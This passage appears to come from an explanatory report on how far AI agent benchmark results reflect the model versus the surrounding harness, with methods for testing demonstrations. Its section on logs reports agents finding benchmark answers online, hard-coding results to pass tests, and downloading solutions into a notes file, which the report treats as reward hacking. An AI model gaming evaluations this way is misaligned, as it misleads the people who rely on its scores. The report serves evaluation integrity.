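*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separately estimates the effects of models and harnesses on scores in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark that Barakhov used. Choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. Guo and colleagues examined the same benchmark's leaderboard and found gaps between harnesses much larger than most entries' standard errors, but concluded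 that the agents still depended heavily on the model's planning and coding ability.

At least one large gap on this benchmark came from a time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, auditors corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, then moved OpenAI models from the Codex harness to Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but the gap closed when they allowed more time per task. A slow harness is a drawback for a waiting user, but this gap is weak evidence of which tasks the model can solve.

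### Comparing a harness change with a rerun

Scores also change when nobody changes anything. Let f be the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs of the same agent, and n the number of tasks. Each of those tasks adds one to the number solved or subtracts one, with equal probability. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is:

SD = √(f / n)

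With f = 0.13, this is 5.4 percentage points for 45 tasks, 3.6 for 100 and 1.7 for 445. A difference between two harnesses must be about twice that size before chance is an unlikely explanation.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured f directly. Dickson reported the first version of this Shandong University study, and the revised version covers seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. As before, rerunning an agent changed the outcome of a median 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

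If each harness handled particular tasks better, it should do better on those tasks again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this on the hard tasks with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, one harness's result differed from the other's in both runs, and the same harness did better both times in 5 of them. When they compared the two models this way, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases.

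The larger set of 445 tasks can reveal smaller differences. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within five points of each other for each of the four models tested on it, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This is surprisingly good for mini-SWE-agent, which has no way to shorten a long history.

OpenCode was less consistent. With Qwen3.8-27B it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because it let replies end at the maximum length, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. It did so in both runs, although its lead on the larger set was under two points.

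Noise can easily be mistaken for a harness effect. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Across both runs, the difference was not significant.

Liu and Han found that reruns of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 6 to 8% of outcomes on the larger set. At that rate, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three points, but the two runs in Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three grid never differed by more than one. Even with that much noise, the harness effects of 8.5 to 13 points would stand out, but most of the differences between the models would not.

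### HarnessTax, a private test suite and the Scaffold Effect

HarnessTax, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena, tested seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. According to Dickson, the models attempted 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks three times, and changing the harness moved pass rates by only a few points. With so few tasks, chance could easily change any one model's pass rate by that much. Some agents also had little room to improve. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that the best pairing of model and harness succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one of the benchmarks.

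Arjmandi used private tasks to avoid the risk that models had seen them in training. Besides the Claude Opus 4.8 comparison, he tested GPT-5.5, which solved 55.6% of the tasks in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in an independent one. The 95% interval for the difference was −4.4 to +6.9 points for GPT-5.5 and −10.0 to +7.5 for Opus. The study therefore found no average advantage for a developer's own harness, but it could have missed a moderate one.

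Arjmandi's choice of tasks also limits the result. He first ran 256 tasks with Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's harness, and their results differed on 24. He kept those 24 and added 56 others, which raised the share of tasks with differing results from 9% to 30%. The averages cover only these 80 tasks and might differ on the full set.

Vats and Golev ran each combination of model and harness once on 50 tasks, so a single task was worth two points. Changing the harness moved scores by 0 to 8 points and changing the model moved them by 4 to 10, and neither range is clearly larger than noise. The harness more clearly affected how the agents failed. Both models tended to stop without a solution in Goose, to submit wrong solutions or run out of turns in OpenHands, and to run out of time in OpenCode. Users can therefore face quite different problems with two harnesses that have equal pass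 rates.

### Differences in cost

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate, but the size of the cost gap depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM's pass rate was not detectably higher in the most expensive harness, Claude Code (41 of 90 attempts), than in the cheapest, OpenCode (36 of 90).

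Some of the tokens an agent uses come from text that the harness sends with every model call. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. A harness that sends less text per call can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

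The way researchers connect and measure a harness can also distort its reported cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 5- to 30-fold gap between Pi and Claude Code, but its open models were connected to Claude Code through a translation program. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a separate test in which Claude Code, running through such a program, received almost none of the usual savings for repeated input, while other harnesses received them on 56 to 85% of their input. Arjmandi corrected his cost figures after discovering that his software had counted repeated input twice for some harnesses.

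### Why the shares differ so much

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most sharply with the three-by-three grid. The study ran AI agents on scientific tasks, using three models in two harnesses across eight fields, including chemical analysis and molecular simulation. In its statistical model of success, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance. The language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4%, and the scope of the task for 30.1%.

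Their choices favored the model about as strongly as Zhang and colleagues' choices favored the harness. GPT-4o was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much weaker, while both harnesses were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model reasoned and asked for tools. A harness that ran experiments in a fixed order or rejected untested conclusions might have had a larger effect.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a much stronger form of help, starting agents with steps copied from a successful attempt. One or two steps improved results on simple workflows, but on harder problems, such as working out a molecule's structure, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This supports the view that the models' reasoning was the main obstacle, though the experiment did not test better harnesses.

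A single large experiment can produce either answer. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, making 53,100 attempts in total. Eleven of the models ran in every harness. The first two rows below follow the published analysis, and the last applies the same split to the published scores of the three best models. The ratio is the same measure for which Zhang and colleagues reported a value of 7.80.

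| Models included | Model's share | Harness's share | Interaction | Harness-to-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| Best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 0.4 |
| Best three | 2% | 55% | 43% | 2.2 |

The tasks and harnesses are the same in every row. The best three models averaged between 61.4% and 62.5%, so differences between them could account for little of the variance. Most of the harness's share in that row comes from Claude Code, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored seven to eight points below their averages. Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly above its average there, which is why the interaction between model and harness is so large.

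Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but its average exceeded Pi's by only 0.01 points. The ranking also depended on the grading. When Koc and colleagues stopped requiring agents to name their sources and deal with outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first.

The same ratio also varies with the type of task. *MedicalHarness* (2026) measured it for five models and five harnesses on medical tasks, and it ranged from 0.18 for tasks that tested tool use to 0.64 for tasks that tested memory. Among three of the models, it reached 1.45 on the memory tasks. The higher ratios on memory tasks make sense because a model depends on the harness for any memory of earlier calls. Across a broader collection of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst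 harness.

### Faulty connections and short contexts

Some apparent harness effects come from the code that passes an agent's work to the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on 350 software repair tasks. The agent scored 19.3% with a bare connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a complete one. The first version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.

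With the bare connection, the benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the submitted changes to the software. The complete connection collects the changes directly from the edited files, whatever the agent writes in its closing message. The problem was in the bare connection, though someone who saw only the 19.3% might have blamed the model or OpenClaw.

Other effects appear only when the model has little room for context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 repair tasks, with context limited to 20,480 tokens. The first kept the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second configuration raised complete solutions from 43 to 72, and the same configuration also helped three other models.

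A gain of 17 points on 169 tasks is much too large for ordinary noise. The experiment changes less than a swap between two commercial harnesses does, though it cannot separate the effect of shortening the history from the effect of stepping in. Shortening may matter less when there is more room in the context. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, but it also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses, which shorten the history.

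People who run small models on their own hardware are more likely to face a tight limit on context length. On the graphics card that McClendon and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B at full precision had room for only 12,000 tokens. Lewis's result is more relevant to such a setup than a comparison of leading models with very long contexts.

### What the grids can show about small models

The 7.80 ratio can't be applied to small models, because Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to leading models of similar strength. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) is more relevant. It reports results for each of three open models in six harnesses, where each pairing made one attempt at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-Small has 24 billion parameters. The other two models have 30 and 80 billion but use only about 3 billion for each token. The table shows the number of tasks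 solved.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

The best and worst harnesses for a model are 28 to 44 points apart, far more than noise could explain. The harness accounts for 56% of the variance, the model for 10%, and the interaction between the two for 34%. The apparent conflict with Liu and Han may come from the choice of harnesses, since the two studies share only OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Qwen's results differ by four points between those two harnesses, and GLM's by two.

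Many of the larger gaps involve AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which take the model through set stages. Zhao and colleagues ran both systems without some of the usual testing steps, so the low scores may understate what these systems can do. Devstral's gap between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent probably reflects its training, since its developers built the model with the company behind OpenHands.

For each model, the six harnesses together solved 10 to 16 more tasks than the best harness alone. Six attempts in a single harness would also solve more tasks than one attempt, so this result does not show that the harnesses have complementary strengths.

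Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a cheaper model can gain more from a good harness. Switching from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent raised GLM 5.1's score from 62.9% to 73.1%, and the cheaper Qwen 3.6-flash's from 38.5% to 62.8%. Qwen failed more often under GenericAgent, so it had more room to improve, but the switch also removed a larger share of its failures, 40% compared with 27% for GLM. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it cannot establish a general rule.

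A more elaborate harness can also make a small model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 20 successive requests on the same software project. GLM-5.3-Flash scored up to 29 points lower in harnesses with more tools than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke existing features more often. Three stronger models mostly stayed within five points. GLM-5.3-Flash had varied little between harnesses on the separate tasks that Liu and Han used, so grids of separate tasks can evidently miss a weakness that appears over a long series of requests.

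Small models may also differ in how much the harness affects them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four inexpensive models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness added a reviewer, the best result of the four models. When it had to search for the bank's policy, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst of the four. The harness had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The overall test for an interaction between model and harness was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

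None of ShellBench's general-purpose harnesses came close to making a weak model perform like a strong one. GPT-6 Luna's best score was 21.3%, while GPT-6 Astra's worst was 55.4%. If Luna matched Astra on such tasks in a demonstration, the demonstration probably involved easier examples, extra attempts or task-specific code. ShellBench doesn't measure how much task-specific code could help, because none of its harnesses included any.

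A model's share of the variance in scores does not measure how much of the work it did. On ComtradeBench's duplicates task, the model accounts for 37% of the variance in F₁ scores across seven models and two harnesses, the harness for 26%, and their interaction for 37%. In half of those runs, however, the harness produced the data by itself.

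## How to test what a demonstration shows about its model

A grid of scores can show that changing the model or the harness matters, but not which of them was responsible for the result of a particular demonstration. An outsider with access to the agent can investigate this with nine checks, most of which involve little more than rerunning the agent under changed conditions. The number of checks needed depends on the claim being tested.

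### Choosing the claim first

A dental practice buying an email assistant needs to test only the whole agent, on its own patients' messages, but it should also check how much the agent costs to run. Kapoor and colleagues found two agents whose accuracy on one set of web tasks differed by only two percentage points, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack also needs to test the whole agent, in the best harness an attacker could plausibly use. A small model that fails in a bare loop could still be dangerous in a better harness. The European Union's code of practice for AI places a similar requirement on the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their evaluations must match the capabilities of potential misusers as well as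 the model's expected use. The code's examples of what to adapt include the harness, the tools and the amount of computation.

The claim also determines which score to report. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, on 500 software repair tasks. The model solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. By the paper's calculation, five attempts at each task would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. An attacker who can recognize a success can discard the failures, so a risk assessor should look at the 52.9%. A company that plans to leave the agent unattended may care more about the 15.5%.

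A comparison of models has to isolate what each model contributes, so every model has to run in the same harness, and preferably in a second one too, in case the first happens to suit one model. The claim that a small model did a job largely by itself is the hardest to support and may need all nine checks.

### Nine checks and what they rule out

| Check | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
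| List each decision that success depends on and who makes it | The harness made the decisions credited to the model |
| Run a no-model baseline | The task, or the harness, needs no model |
| Swap in a weaker and a stronger model | Any model would have done as well |
| Swap in a minimal harness | The result depends on this particular harness |
| Match calls, tokens and retries | Extra attempts account for the advantage |
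| Repeat the runs | The result was luck |
| Use tasks the builders had not seen | The builders prepared or tuned the solution in advance |
| Score against the true answer | The scorer rewards something other than correct work |
| Read the logs | The agent had leaked answers or help from a person |

If fixed rules inside the harness do as well as the model, the demonstration is not evidence of the model's ability, and the tester has little reason to go on to swap models.

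### Decisions and no-model baselines

For the dental assistant, the decisions would include which messages need a reply, which slot to offer, how to phrase the offer and when to hand over to the receptionist. The tester marks each one as the model's or the harness's. The ComtradeBench audit by Zhang and colleagues sets the condition that the model must make every decision the claim credits to it. If the code is hard to follow, the tester can alter one of the model's replies before the harness processes it. Suppose the model proposes Tuesday at nine and the tester changes this to Thursday at two, which is also free. If the patient is still offered Tuesday at nine, the harness chose the slot.

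A no-model baseline can be a separate script or the existing harness with fixed or random replies in place of the model's. The script tests whether the task needs a language model at all, and the substituted replies test whether that harness needs one. The Towers of Hanoi doesn't need a model, because a short script makes every move correctly, but random replies inside MAKER's harness would almost certainly fail within a few moves, so that harness does need one.

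Trying more than one baseline is worthwhile because scorers have different gaps. On some *τ-bench* tasks, an agent passes by doing nothing. Others require only a trivial piece of text, such as the number 4, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can pass these by giving random responses or returning all the data it has.

### Changing the model and the harness

If a much weaker model does equally well in the same harness, the task did not require the model in the demonstration. If a stronger model does no better, the harness may be limiting both, or the scores may have reached a ceiling.

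Keeping the model fixed is difficult because the model served under a given name can change. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version came out. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to several hosts, could by default send successive calls to copies of a model running at different numerical precisions. A tester should record the host, the exact version and the date.

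A harness swap usually replaces the original harness with a minimal one. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, tried a version of this swap on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of about 150 long professional tasks. They removed the features that make OpenClaw a personal assistant and kept its core loop. The smaller harness scored about as well, used 44% fewer input tokens and cost 41% less, so the removed features probably contributed little to OpenClaw's score on these tasks.

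However, a low score in a minimal harness does not prove that the full harness was doing the model's work. On ComtradeBench, the minimal harness required models to copy out every record, which may be why the weakest models scored zero. Minimal harnesses also do not always lower scores. Bjarnason and colleagues compared their minimal harness, nano-agent, with the more elaborate R2E-Gym. The table gives averages over ten runs of 500 tasks, with the control for random variation in replies set to zero.

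| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 (123 billion parameters) | 63.8% | 35.4% |

The more elaborate harness, R2E-Gym, raised Qwen's score slightly but lowered Devstral's by 28 points. Testing Devstral only in R2E-Gym would have understated its performance by nearly half. Testing in a second, minimal harness is therefore a sensible precaution before attributing a low score to the model.

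### A two-by-two example

Suppose a demonstration reports that a small model solved 70% of 100 tasks. A tester runs the small model and a large one in the full harness and in a minimal one, with these invented results:

| | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain from the full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Large model | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Gain from the large model | 40 points | 5 points | |

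Zhang and colleagues, whose three-by-three grid gave the ratio of 7.80, accept a two-by-two grid as the smallest design for separating the effects of a model and a harness. Each of two models is run in each of two harnesses. The tasks, their order, the scoring, the model settings and the stopping rules must be the same in all four cells.

The score rises by 55 points from the worst pairing to the best. If the tester improves the harness first, the harness adds 50 points and the larger model adds 5. If the tester changes the model first, the model adds 40 and the harness adds 15. Averaging over the two orders gives:

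Harness: (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5 points

Model: (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points

This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the two models or harnesses makes it the true split. The harness adds at least 15 points in either order, and the larger model adds at least 5. The other 35 points are credited to whichever improvement is made first, because either one is enough to gain them, and averaging divides them equally. Splitting the variance of the four scores instead would credit 57% to the harness, 27% to the model and 16% to their interaction.

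Replacing the minimal harness with the full one raises the small model's score from 20% to 70%, while switching to the large model once the full harness is in place adds only 5 points. Anyone who plans to call the small model from a simple loop of their own should expect a score closer to 20% than to 70%.

The four scores don't measure how well the full harness would do without a model. If it scored 65% with fixed rules supplying the replies, the small model would account for only five points of the demonstration's 70%, even though the harness raises the model's score by 50 points.

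Chance affects some of these differences much more than others. If p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error of a score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A pass rate of 70% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the agent's pass rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. The 5-point difference between the models in the full harness has a standard error of about 6.3 points if the errors are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The large model's 15-point gain has a standard error of 6.5 points and is only just distinguishable from chance, while the small model's 50-point gain is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing results task by task usually reduces these errors, because every combination of model and harness is tested on the same tasks.

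### Whether the two can be separated at all

People read benchmark scores as rankings of models, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such a ranking is uninformative if each model ran in a different, undisclosed harness. This is their response to the objection that crediting either the model or the harness with a result is a mistake, because users only ever use the two together. They agree that real products work this way and that a better harness is a real improvement for users.

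The objection is right that the 35 shared points in the example belong to neither the model nor the harness alone. It would also be unfair to call a minimal harness the model's natural state if its developers trained it to use particular tools. But the result of a swap is still meaningful in both cases, because a user about to move the small model to the minimal harness needs to know that it would lose 50 points there.

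### Giving both agents the same budget

A harness that calls the model ten times should have to beat a simpler agent that also gets ten calls. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined comparisons from nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model calls receive one another's answers. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 of the comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them, for example by voting.

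One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, tested debates among five copies of a model. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, the debate 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the five copies gave before the debate began, so the debating that followed took extra computation and lowered accuracy by about three points. Comparing the debate only with the single answer would show an apparent gain of 4.5 points instead.

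The comparison works even though the vote and the debate had unequal budgets. A tester can show that a feature isn't worth the resources it uses by finding a plain agent that used no more and scored at least as well. To show that the feature is worth those resources, the tester has to compare it with a plain agent that used at least as many. If the plain agent used fewer and scored lower, the comparison doesn't settle whether the feature is worthwhile. This is the case for McClendon and colleagues' three-role harness, because the plain agent made fewer model calls.

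The right number of extra answers can be surprisingly large. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, each reads the others' latest answers from the second round on, and r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

For five agents and two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length (r = 0.5), k is 20. A comparison at equal token use should therefore take the vote over 20 answers from the single model instead of five.

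No comparison can match everything at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends choosing what to match before seeing the results, and lists the options: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate attempts, and the use of outside tools or checkers.

Even token use is hard to match between agents that take many steps, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will need. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) approximated a match in its tests on websites by allowing the plain agent 15 steps, which usually kept its token use below that of the agents with added memory or skills. If the plain agent keeps up under these conditions, the additions were not worth their tokens, but if it falls behind, it may only have needed more steps.

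### Repeated runs, new tasks and true answers

The standard error in the two-by-two example includes chance variation from both the choice of tasks and the runs. Repeating the same 100 tasks reduces only the variation from the runs, so a tester who wants to generalize to other tasks also needs more tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each of their tests ten times to measure the variation between runs. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. These differences remained when the model's randomness setting was zero, partly because the software that runs a model introduces small variations of its own. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, their analysis showed that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed, but a 50-point gain like the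 small model's would be obvious after one.

Repeated runs are useful only if the tester reports all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. Doing so gives the agent extra attempts that the reader doesn't know about, so the tester should fix the number of runs in advance.

New tasks help to show whether the builders put solutions into the harness or adjusted it until it passed particular tests. Public benchmarks are a poor source of such tasks because their solutions can become public. For example, Terminal-Bench removed two tasks for version 4.0 for this reason. An outsider can write new tasks after the builders have finished the harness, or change the names, numbers and layout in the original task. If the score falls, the new tasks may just be harder. Running an unrelated agent on both the original and new tasks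 would help to check this.

Testers can check a scorer without calling a model by giving it prepared submissions, as in the ComtradeBench audit. Zhang and colleagues also did this with 400 entries from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct requests to software functions. For each entry, they submitted the correct request and four faulty ones, with errors such as a wrong function name or invented values. The scorer accepted every correct request and rejected all 1,600 faulty ones. This shows that the scorer can recognize a correct request, but not that the request would work when run.

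A faulty scorer can make scores a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can do, even when they remain a reasonable guide to which agent is better. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that correcting the defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

### What logs have revealed

A log records each model call, the reply and the action that followed. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to review logs systematically for their HAL leaderboard. Docent uses language models to search logs for behavior that a researcher describes. The team then checked a sample of its findings by hand.

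The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in a harness from the official *τ-bench* repository. The harness gives the model a few solved examples before each airline task, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness, and they excluded all of its results. They say they would not have discovered the leak from the scores alone. The file covers only the airline tasks, so the leak does not directly affect the ComtradeBench auditors' experiment on the shop tasks.

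The logs also contained eight cases in which an agent found a benchmark's answers online. In other cases, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to get past the tests. In some runs, agents may have received too little credit. On three of the benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the agents would have succeeded without these obstacles, because finding out would require removing the obstacle and restarting each run from the point of failure.

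CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI systems, warns that checking only a few logs may miss infrequent cheating, and suggests using AI tools to review more of them.

Terminal-Bench has had several cases of hidden help. Its *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the program for one agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions. Another agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files during setup, which its developers described as an accident. The log of model calls might not reveal encrypted solutions, but testing the agent on new tasks would, because the program could not contain their answers.

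ForgeCode, another coding agent, is a less clear-cut case. It begins each task by writing a file of notes called AGENTS.md. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet in multiple runs and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

In an audit by DebugML, which Huang and Sun cite, replacing the tainted runs with runs of the same model in a clean harness lowered ForgeCode's pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%, so most of the original score did not depend on the tainted runs. The downloaded solutions may not account for the whole 10.1-point drop, since the replacement runs also lost any legitimate help that ForgeCode's harness gave on those tasks.

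The two accounts also differ on who was responsible. Huang and Sun describe harnesses that "injected" answer keys into the context, which suggests the developers put them there. In Terminal-Bench's account, the agent fetched the solutions as it worked. Terminal-Bench lists the case under cheating, its term for improper help from the people who submit an agent. Yet setting individual runs to zero is its penalty for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the intended skill. Terminal-Bench now requires logs for every successful run and uses an AI judge to look for reward hacking.

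### The Harness Card

Even published research often leaves out the details needed for these checks. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit because papers reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers could not tell whether the harness, the model's settings, the selection of tasks or the version of the scorer had differed.

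Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a Harness Card, a form that describes the harness in seven parts. The table includes the entries for the full harness in their three-by-three grid.

| Part | What the card describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its network access, and its time and step limits | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
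| Tools | Which tools the model has and how errors appear | Only tools relevant to the task, structured error messages |
| Context | Length limit, summaries, retrieval and lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five earlier steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, retries and returns to earlier states | Up to three attempts, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
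| Observability | What the logs contain | Full logs, ten saved checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Self-checks, output validation, detection of unusual behavior |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted actions |

The card would let a reader see, for example, that one agent could retry failed steps and another could not. It does not directly record who makes each decision, so the reader has to work this out from the entries. It also has no separate place for the wording of the instructions, task-specific notes, or the tasks the builders used to develop the harness. Barakhov's harness, for example, contained a note on cracking passwords, which a complete card could omit.

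### When there is only a video

A viewer who has only a video cannot run any of the checks, but can put some of the same questions to the presenter:

- How many times did the agent attempt this task, and why did the presenter choose this run?
- Did the builders use this task, or similar ones, while developing the harness?
- What did the harness give the model besides the request on the screen?
- How many model calls did the run take, how many replies did the harness reject, and did a person step in?
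- What happened with a cheaper model, or with no model?
- How did the presenter confirm that the result was correct?

Readers could answer several of these questions from the complete log. A presenter who has tried a cheaper model in the same harness can report the result of that swap.

On its own, an unedited video of a correct result shows only that the agent can succeed at least once. A live run on tasks that the viewer brings is much better evidence. If the agent completes five out of five, a success rate below about 55% is unlikely, because an agent with that rate would complete all five only about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This tests the whole agent, which is enough for a buyer. A viewer who wants to know about the model can ask the presenter to repeat the five tasks with a much weaker model in the same harness.
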